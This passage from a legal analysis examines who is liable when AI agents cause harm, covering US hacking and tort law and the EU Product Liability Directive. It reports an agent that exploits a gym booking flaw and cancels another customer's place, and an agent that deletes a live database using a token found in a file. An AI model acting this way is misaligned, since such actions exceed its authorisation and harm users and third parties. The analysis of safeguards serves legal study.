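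Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar position in September 2026. He said that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Two years earlier, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*, Ferguson had dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are consistent if responsibility falls on the business that uses a tool rather than on its developer. However, Ferguson's remarks don't bind the courts, and private victims can't sue under the FTC Act.

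### When the agent enters someone else's computer

If an agent breaks into another company's system, the victim's lawyers will consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law. It is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, a claimant relying on the Act's ban on taking information must show that the defendant:

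- intentionally accessed a computer;
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation they had;
- thereby obtained information from a protected computer, a term that covers practically any computer on the internet; and
- caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Other parts of the Act cover damage, and the broadest applies even if the damage was unintended, but the unauthorised access must still be intentional. The Act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim cannot use it to sue a vendor merely for selling a negligently designed agent.

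The intent requirement protects many users. Suppose someone asks an agent to collect prices from a supplier's website, and the agent guesses a password and downloads the customer list. The user wanted the prices and may not have known that the agent had entered a private part of the site. A court would be more likely to find intent if the user had told the agent to get past the login page, or had watched it do so without stopping it.

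A user controls their account, but the website owner controls the computers that hold it, which makes authorisation difficult. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), discussed in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. The court compared the platform to a bank, which can ban a customer's friend for turning up with a shotgun even if the customer lent the friend the key to a safe deposit box.

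Amazon relied on that case in November 2025 when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon said the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms. On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had not given it, whether or not the users had.

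At the appeal hearing in June, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. The panel lifted the order on 4 August without needing to answer him, because Perplexity was probably not the one accessing Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which makes the user the person who gains access. The technical design mattered because Comet runs on the user's machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, and those servers never contact Amazon's directly. An agent like OpenClaw on a home computer resembles Comet in this respect, but a service that logs in from the vendor's own servers might not.

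WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents. The panel ruled narrowly and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents". The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands, and the case returns to the district court.

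Perplexity's win also creates a risk for its customers. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user is the natural defendant when the site owner objects. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's piece, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against users. The panel was uneasy about that possibility and cited the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But it noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Because the panel decided the case on access, it did not settle whether a user's permission can substitute for Amazon's.

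### The fitness-class booking

Australia's ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a man called Andrew had asked an AI agent, OpenClaw, to book his gym classes. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a security flaw and booked classes months beyond the normal limit. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the system let one customer cancel another's place, and it cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it said it couldn't.

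The story rests largely on Andrew's account and messages. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. He was reportedly using Claude, but Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, pointed out that nobody had named the exact model and said the latest models usually refuse to act this way. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, treated the report as a warning about agents that take shortcuts and noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal.

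That detail would matter in a hacking case because Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. On the reported facts, Andrew wanted a better place in the queue but did not know how the agent would get it. An American claimant would have to prove similar intent under the CFAA, as well as at least $5,000 in losses.

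Negligence fits the facts better because it depends on what a reasonable user would have expected. The first request, to book a class, was innocent. The second is harder to defend, because moving up a waiting list means passing someone else, and by then Andrew may have known that the agent had already bypassed the booking limit. He could have told it to use only the options the gym offered its members. But the displaced customer lost only a place in a queue, which is unlikely to justify a lawsuit. The booking company might have a larger claim for the cost of investigating and repairing its records, although its failure to check who was cancelling a reservation would probably reduce what it could recover.

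## The vendor pays: negligence and product liability in the United States

The case for making the vendor pay is that it supplies the agent's tools and decides which commands the agent can run without approval. Andrew asked OpenClaw for a better place in the queue, but he did neither of those things. In the PocketOS incident, Anysphere had chosen which models Cursor would offer, supplied the tools that turned the model's text into commands and set the default permissions. By Crane's account, it also advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Cursor was the last software that could have stopped the deletion request before it reached Railway. A vendor also hears about accidents from many customers, while each user usually learns only from their own.

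Anysphere might argue that the bad decision came from someone else's model, but New York's highest court rejected a similar defence in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). The wooden spokes of a car wheel had crumbled, and the driver was thrown out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and sold the car through a dealer. The court still held Buick liable for negligence because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Product liability law also treats a company that sells another firm's product under its own name as its manufacturer.

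A model is harder to inspect than a wheel because it may pass a test a thousand times and then fail. But a vendor can still test what its own software does when the model proposes a dangerous command.

No American court appears to have ruled yet on who must pay when an agent running on someone's own machine destroys data. In June 2026, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz described liability for AI agents as unsettled and expected courts to apply familiar doctrines. A claimant would probably plead several claims together, because each requires different proof.

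### Negligence

The parties in a negligence case usually argue about whether the defendant took reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Suppose a vendor could hold every cloud deletion until the user confirmed it. The change would cost $300,000 a year in engineering and lost time, and would prevent 40 accidents averaging $20,000 each. The vendor would be careless to leave it out, because the accidents would cost $800,000. If the change prevented only ten accidents, they would cost $200,000, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

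Courts seldom have figures like these, so they look at what the company knew and did. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz lists testing before release, monitoring, human oversight and incident response among the things a court might examine. Earlier accidents help the claimant by showing that the risk was known, so Crane's list of previous Cursor failures could matter.

A vendor can't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that its rivals are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand's court still held the tugs' owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

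Causation is harder to prove, because Anysphere would point to the token in the file and to an API that deleted data without confirmation. If such contributions were foreseeable, they usually reduce what a defendant owes but don't cancel it. The claimant also doesn't always have to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that a court could infer fault just from the fact that a driverless car ran a red light. An agent deleting a live database when nobody asked it to looks similar, but the inference is weaker if the user and the cloud host also made mistakes.

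### Design defect and the safer alternative

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Courts apply a risk-utility test, which weighs the product's danger against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer.

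California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A claimant can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Putting that burden on the manufacturer could help someone suing over an agent, because the vendor holds most of the evidence about why it chose a particular default.

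For an agent that runs commands, the alternatives are fairly concrete:

| Alternative design | Likely effect in a case like PocketOS's | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox, on by default, that limits commands to the project folder and approved network addresses | Blocks the request unless the host's address is on the approved list | Some ordinary jobs need wider access |
| Confirmation that the agent cannot supply itself | Lets a person stop the deletion before the request leaves the machine | Interrupts work, and people may approve without reading |
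| A separate store that gives the agent limited keys for each task | Removes the need to search for a token, but doesn't protect one left in a readable file | Takes time to set up |
| Automatic copies before any deletion | Protects local files, but probably not data on a cloud host | Uses storage and may keep data the user wanted to erase |

In the second design, the confirmation has to come through a channel the agent can't operate, such as the user's phone, and the vendor's code has to hold the command until the answer arrives. Many command-line programs ask "Are you sure?" and accept a typed "yes", or offer a setting that skips the question, and an agent that can type commands can usually give that answer or use that setting itself. Telling the model in the system prompt to ask first would not be enough. The confirmation message should also name the target and the action, although Cursor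 might not know that a volume contained a customer's live data.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is good evidence that a sandbox is practical, but the claimant also has to show that the lack of one caused the particular loss. The gaps in Claude Code's sandbox would help a vendor argue that a sandbox wouldn't have prevented the accident. For instance, one that restricts only files might not have stopped a request to Railway.

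OpenClaw raises a different problem because it offers a sandbox but leaves it off by default. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), where a bus company had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm, New York's highest court held that a product without an optional safety device is not defective if the buyer knows the product and the device well, the product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks for its own use. A vendor could use that reasoning against an experienced system administrator, but it would be much less persuasive against a hobbyist who followed the installation guide and never learned that the sandbox existed.

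### Warnings and advertised safeguards

A failure-to-warn claim requires a foreseeable risk that a reasonable warning would have reduced. The claimant usually must also show that they would have acted differently if warned. Vendors don't have to warn about obvious dangers, and by 2026 most users knew that AI makes mistakes. Fewer may have realised that an agent could find a key in an unrelated file and use it on a live system. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz gives a similar example, in which a vendor fails to tell a business about the risks of an agent that enters other companies' systems on its own.

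Crane's own evidence would complicate this claim, because he had written safety rules for the agent and so knew it could do damage. But he says he didn't know how much power the token had, and Railway was better placed to tell him that. Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a danger out of its product should do so, even if it has warned users about it.

Lawsuits over advertising depend on what the vendor promised. To prove fraud, a customer must show that the vendor made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or didn't care, and intended the customer to rely on it. The customer must also show that they reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. Negligent misrepresentation requires only that the vendor had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement. A claim for breach of an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product,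 doesn't depend on what the vendor knew or intended.

"Safe and reliable" is probably too vague to support any of these claims. A court can test a statement that guardrails stop destructive commands, but a request to a cloud host might fall outside that promise if the guardrails covered only a published list of commands. Anysphere could also use Crane's own safety rules to argue that he hadn't relied on its guardrails. Crane would have a much better case if he could show that Anysphere knew the guardrails didn't work.

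### Whether software is a product

Strict product liability applies to products but generally not to services or ideas, which makes software hard to classify. The *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property but allows courts to include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

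A federal court applied a similar distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed her early-stage ruling.

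Product liability is easier to argue for an agent than for a chatbot. Garcia's lawyers had to separate the app's design from its words, but a command that deletes a database is a technical operation, much closer to the aeronautical chart than to the mushroom book. The vendor's best reply is that it sells a continuing service, since customers pay a subscription, much of the software changes without their involvement, and the model runs on another company's servers.

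Strict product liability also normally applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products. That probably protects Peter Steinberger, who gave OpenClaw away, better than it protects a company that charges for a hosted version. A negligence claim doesn't require the software to be a product, but someone suing the author of free code would still have to establish a duty of care.

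Lawyers often plead both kinds of claim. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, about a man who attempted suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims can continue. But Lines alleges a physical injury, while PocketOS lost data and working time, for which damages are much harder to recover under American law.

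### Deleted data and the economic loss rule

The economic loss rule prevents many claimants from using tort law to recover money they lost without suffering an injury or damage to property. The rule exists mainly to stop customers from using a negligence claim to escape a contract that already divides the risk, and to prevent a single accident from creating liability to everyone whose income it affects. Damage to the product itself normally counts as economic loss, but damage to the claimant's other property does not.

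Whether the rule blocks a claim over deleted files may therefore depend on whether the files count as property and whether erasing them counts as damage. Courts have given different answers in different settings. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury Insurance* (2003), customers had complained that AOL's software disrupted their computers and caused them to lose data. A federal appeals court held that data and software were not "tangible property" under AOL's insurance policy. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007), however, New York's highest court allowed a former insurance agent to sue over the taking of his electronic records, as he could have over paper ones. A vendor could cite the first case and a claimant the second, though neither involved a careless deletion.

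Even if PocketOS's database counted as its property, the rental firms would have a harder case, because they lost time and bookings through damage to another company's data. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a leaking gas storage site sued for the income they lost when residents moved away. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage. It kept an exception for special relationships, such as that between a contractor and a particular business its work is meant to benefit. As far as Crane's account shows, Anysphere had no such relationship with the rental firms, so they may recover nothing even though the liability cap in Cursor's terms doesn't apply to them.

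The economic loss rule doesn't bar every fraud claim. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a manufacturer had bought helicopter clutches that came with false certificates about how the supplier had made them. California's Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer's fraud claim even though its losses were financial. PocketOS could make a similar argument if Anysphere knowingly made false claims about its guardrails. It could also sue for breach of contract, which the rule doesn't prevent, but the cap would limit what it could recover.

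### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The closest case so far involves CrowdStrike's Falcon, security software that runs with extensive privileges on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed more than eight million Windows machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, affecting some 1.3 million customers, and said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia over more than $500 million in losses.

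On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing or a staged rollout. According to *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star, the judge noted Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have caught the error. Delta bases the trespass claim on its statement that it had opted out of automatic updates and so had not given CrowdStrike permission to install this one.

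Reports disagree about whether Delta's fraud claim survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge dismissed it outright, while The Star says a narrower version about a promise not to create an "unauthorized back door" survived. The Star's account fits better with the judge's comment, quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, that the fraud allegation was "more limited than the claim Delta has alleged".

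The ruling doesn't help decide whether software is a product, because Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. Ellerbe found Delta's general arguments against applying the economic loss rule unpersuasive, but the rule didn't end the case. In a passage quoted by Transportation Today, she called both companies "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have contracted out of the rule.

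CrowdStrike's contract caps its liability and excludes indirect losses, and its lawyer expects it to owe at most a few million dollars. Georgia courts generally refuse to let such clauses protect a company from its own gross negligence, so Delta's chance of recovering more may depend on proving gross negligence. That claim has survived so far, but Delta is still a long way from winning. At this stage, a Georgia court can dismiss a claim only if it is certain that the claimant could not succeed. CrowdStrike reported in its filing for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, was still going on.

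The case helps an injured Cursor customer because it shows that an American court will at least consider a serious negligence claim against a vendor whose privileged software disables a customer's machines. But the faulty update crashed computers reliably, so one test might have caught it, while an agent may delete the wrong folder only once in many thousands of jobs. The customer's lawyers would therefore do better to argue that the vendor should have included a sandbox or a confirmation step than to argue that more testing would have revealed the exact mistake.

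The trespass claim is harder to apply to an agent, because the customer invites it onto the machine. The case would be closer to Delta's, which involved a refusal of automatic updates, if the customer had selected a read-only mode and the agent changed files anyway. The customer would still have to show that the vendor knew about the unauthorised access. Ellerbe found that Delta had sufficiently alleged that CrowdStrike's access was "knowingly committed", and a company that sends out an update at least knows it is doing so. Anysphere had no comparable knowledge of one command on one customer's machine.

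A vendor can pay a lot before any plaintiff wins. CrowdStrike recorded $18.1 million in expenses, net of insurance, for the outage and related matters in that quarter. However, its insurers will cover the full cost of its settlement offers to certain customers, which weakens the deterrent for the company.

### Strict liability and the bills in Congress

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he doubts courts would hold AI companies strictly liable under existing law if judges regard the technology as good for society. American courts have traditionally reserved the strictest rules for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and they weigh an activity's value to the community among other factors. In Calo's view, claimants would have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is difficult while the industry has few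 settled standards.

The outcome he predicts would hurt claimants in design cases less than it might seem, because when a court requires a reasonable alternative design, much of the evidence is the same for strict liability and negligence. Stricter rules would matter more for accidents that no reasonable design would have prevented, since a careful vendor currently owes nothing for them.

Calo also expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security. This could happen because, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains, supervising agents lightly may seem reasonable today but negligent once better practices become established. If most coding agents came with a sandbox switched on, a vendor that left it off would find that choice harder to defend. But the process is slow and depends on cases reaching a judgment, which low liability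 caps discourage.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks state tort law and the FTC's powers can already reach AI companies. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, explains that the bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle whether AI software counts as one. The bill defines a developer to include anyone who designs, codes or substantially modifies an AI system, so it would cover vendors as well as model providers. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken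 express warranties, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. A claimant alleging a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

Two provisions would matter especially for deleted data. The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would remove much of the difficulty with the economic loss rule. It would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A company such as PocketOS might therefore be unable to bring its own claim without an amendment.

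The bill has made little progress. According to the *AI LEAD Act* tracking page on wtfvote.us, the latest action was its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Congress has several newer proposals, and none appears to have become law:

- Hawley's bill on hacking by AI agents would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Roll Call described the bill as planned on 1 October 2026, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported later that day that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced it.
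- Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties bring claims against AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A Senate draft would give AI firms a duty of care but also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. Depending on its final wording, that could include California's AB 316.

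## The vendor pays: the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already adopted much of what the AI LEAD Act proposes for the United States, although its rules mainly protect private individuals. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive (PLD), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software.

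Suppose Lena, a private user, subscribes to a newly launched agent in January 2027 and asks it to remove duplicate files from her laptop. The agent, which runs on another company's model, deletes the only copies of her family photographs. Lena would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it (Article 10(1)).

### Start date and transposition

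Member states have to transpose the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026 (Article 22), so Lena would sue under a national statute. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (Article 2(1)). The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither set of rules, because the old rules cover only products from before that date. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

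Many states will be late. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

Germany has since enacted its law. Parliament passed it on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria closed its consultation on a ministry draft on 12 November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

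A delay in writing the directive into national law matters to victims because a directive alone does not give one private party a claim against another. In *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994), the EU's Court of Justice held that a consumer could not rely on an untransposed directive against a company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from the state that missed the deadline.

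The start date could also cause disputes about software that vendors update every week. "Placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU (Article 4(8)), and Cursor was available there long before December 2026. Anysphere could therefore argue that the 1985 rules still apply to it. But a substantial modification makes software a new product from the date of the update. Unless product safety law sets a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates, changes or increases a danger (Article 4(18)). An update that first let a code editor run commands unattended might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

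### Agents as products, and their manufacturers

Article 4(1) lists software as a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 13 therefore leaves vendors little room to argue that an agent is a service and not a product, an argument still open to them in the United States.

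The directive still does not cover information. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the Court of Justice held that the faulty advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026) concludes that the new rules would not cover dangerously wrong medical advice from a chatbot either.

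The vendor could rely on that exclusion if a chatbot had told Lena which command to type and she had typed it. But her agent ran the command itself, and Recital 13 refers to software that causes damage "through its execution", which describes her case well.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it (Article 4(10)). Anysphere is therefore the manufacturer of Cursor, even if its own code does little of the reasoning. Someone who only uses an agent is not a manufacturer.

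If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU (Article 8(1)(c)). A program that users download from an American website may have neither. The victim could then turn to a fulfilment service provider, but the definition covers companies that store, pack, address and dispatch goods, so it doesn't suit downloads. Even with a good claim, Lena could need to enforce a judgment abroad.

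### Free software

The PLD does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)). Publishing code in an open repository does not normally count as commercial, and neither does supply by a non-profit organisation. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability (recital 14).

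OpenClaw probably falls within the exemption because it has an MIT licence and a planned non-profit foundation. A company that builds OpenClaw into a paid service is liable for defects in the free code as well as in its own, but the volunteers who wrote the free code are not (recital 15). A victim's chance of compensation may therefore depend on whether they installed OpenClaw themselves or paid someone to host it.

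Software doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is free. The free tier of a closed commercial agent is still a product, because Article 4(7) covers supply "free of charge" in the course of business. Open-source tools that companies give away are harder to classify. Januschewsky, who runs a business and builds software, would not expect the exemption to cover a free tool on his company's website, but he says he isn't sure.

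### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7(1)). The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever Lena herself expected. Because the directive protects private data, the public is presumably entitled to expect that an agent won't destroy it.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7(2) bear directly on agents:

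- **How the vendor presents the product.** An advertised guardrail against destructive commands raises the safety that people may expect. A warning alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe (recital 31).
- **Reasonably foreseeable use.** This includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. A user who approves the fortieth prompt of the afternoon without reading it is making that sort of mistake, so a vendor may need a safeguard that doesn't depend on constant attention.
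- **Other products likely to be connected to it.** A vendor of coding agents can foresee that some cloud hosts delete data without asking for confirmation.
- **Safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.** An agent can be defective because attackers can exploit it, even if it works perfectly when nobody attacks it.

Under Recital 32, a manufacturer whose design lets a product develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the resulting harm. The passage is about products that learn after they reach the market, and a model with fixed weights doesn't learn in that sense. Lena's lawyers would argue that the reasoning still applies because the vendor chose to let unpredictable software run commands.

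Not every mistake is a defect. The vendor could argue that the public knows language models sometimes err, and that an agent which errs very rarely is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. That argument is weaker when a simple safeguard, such as moving files to the recycle bin instead of erasing them, would have made the mistake harmless. But Lena could not win just by showing that a rival's agent was safer, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists (Article 7(3)).

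The directive is unclear about whether a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is automatically defective. Wagner points out that the breach is a defect under Article 7(1), but under Article 10(2) it only creates a presumption of one, which the manufacturer can rebut. He expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve the contradiction.

### Evidence and presumptions

Lena knows that her photographs disappeared, but the vendor has the system prompt, the test results and the reports of similar accidents. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence (Article 9(1)). The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present technical material in a form she can understand. The vendor can in turn obtain evidence from her, such as her settings and the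 instructions she typed.

Article 9 disclosure applies only between the parties to a lawsuit. The directive does not regulate disclosure before a lawsuit begins or disclosure by third parties (recital 43), and Wagner confirms that the German bill gives claimants no right to either. If Lena sues only the vendor, she can't use Article 9 to obtain the model provider's logs or tests, which is a practical reason to sue both companies.

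The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations (Article 10(2)):

1. The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The example in recital 46 is a glass bottle that explodes.

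Lena would probably rely on the third. If she asked the agent to remove duplicates and it erased photographs that were not duplicates, that looks like an obvious malfunction. The vendor might argue that her instruction was ambiguous or that the pictures looked nearly identical, and the court would need the session record to decide.

If she establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage (Article 10(3)). Lost files are typical of an agent without protection against accidental deletion, so she should have little trouble meeting this condition.

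Article 10(4) helps claimants when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal role, despite the disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or causal role is likely. Recital 48 gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties exist but doesn't have to prove them. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for this threshold, which may conflict with the directive because Article 3 generally bars states from being stricter or more lenient.

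The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. A vendor that kept detailed logs is much better placed to do so than one that kept none.

### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim for their own losses (Article 5), and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. These are death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the defective product, unless the owner uses the property only for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

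The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. If a defective product ruins a laptop on which a freelance designer keeps family photographs and client work, she can claim for the laptop but not for a file that she uses both privately and for work. Recital 22 excludes data used for professional purposes "even if not exclusively so".

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Covered? | Basis |
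|---|---|---|
| Lena's only copies of her family photographs | Yes | Article 6(1)(c) |
| The same photographs, with a backup she can restore at no cost | Normally nothing to compensate | Recital 20 |
| A private person's address book, also used for freelance work | No | Recital 22 |
| A laptop used for both private and professional purposes | Yes, for damage to the laptop | Article 6(1)(b), recital 25 |
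| PocketOS's production database | No | Articles 5 and 6(1)(c) |
| A rental firm's lost bookings | No | Article 5, recital 24 |
| Private messages sent to a stranger | Not for the leak itself, though data protection law may give a claim | Recitals 20 and 24 |
| Money lost without injury, property damage or data loss | No | Recital 24 |

PocketOS's claim under the directive would therefore fail, both because PocketOS is a company and because it used the database for business. It would have to rely on its contract or on national fault-based law.

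Lena can recover all material losses from the deletion, including a specialist's fee for recovering the files. The old €500 threshold for property damage has gone, as Januschewsky notes, and states may not cap liability (recital 56). If the photographs can't be recovered, she may still receive little, because compensation for non-material loss depends on national law, and German law does not normally provide it for sentimental value. The PLD gives her a clear right to claim, but the sum may be too small to justify a lawsuit unless many users claim together.

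Wagner calls the exclusion of business property absurd. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can claim under the directive, but the owner of a van used only for business cannot. He would have liked Germany to cover both but doubts that EU law allows it. But in *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), the Court of Justice allowed French law to extend strict liability to business property, because the 1985 directive did not harmonise that kind of damage. It is unsettled whether states can still do this under the new directive. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), keeps the exclusion.

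### Whether the model provider is liable too

If a defective component was connected to a product within the manufacturer's control, both the manufacturer and the component's maker are liable (Article 8(1)). When an agent product is a thin layer over a model reached through an API, the model provider's liability depends on whether the model counts as such a component.

The model fits the directive's definitions well. A "related service" is a digital service so connected to a product that the product could not perform one or more of its functions without it (Article 4(3)). Lena's agent can't choose a single command without a model. Article 4(4) makes a related service a kind of component. The directive gives no example involving a language model, but recital 17 mentions a voice assistant that lets people control other products by speaking.

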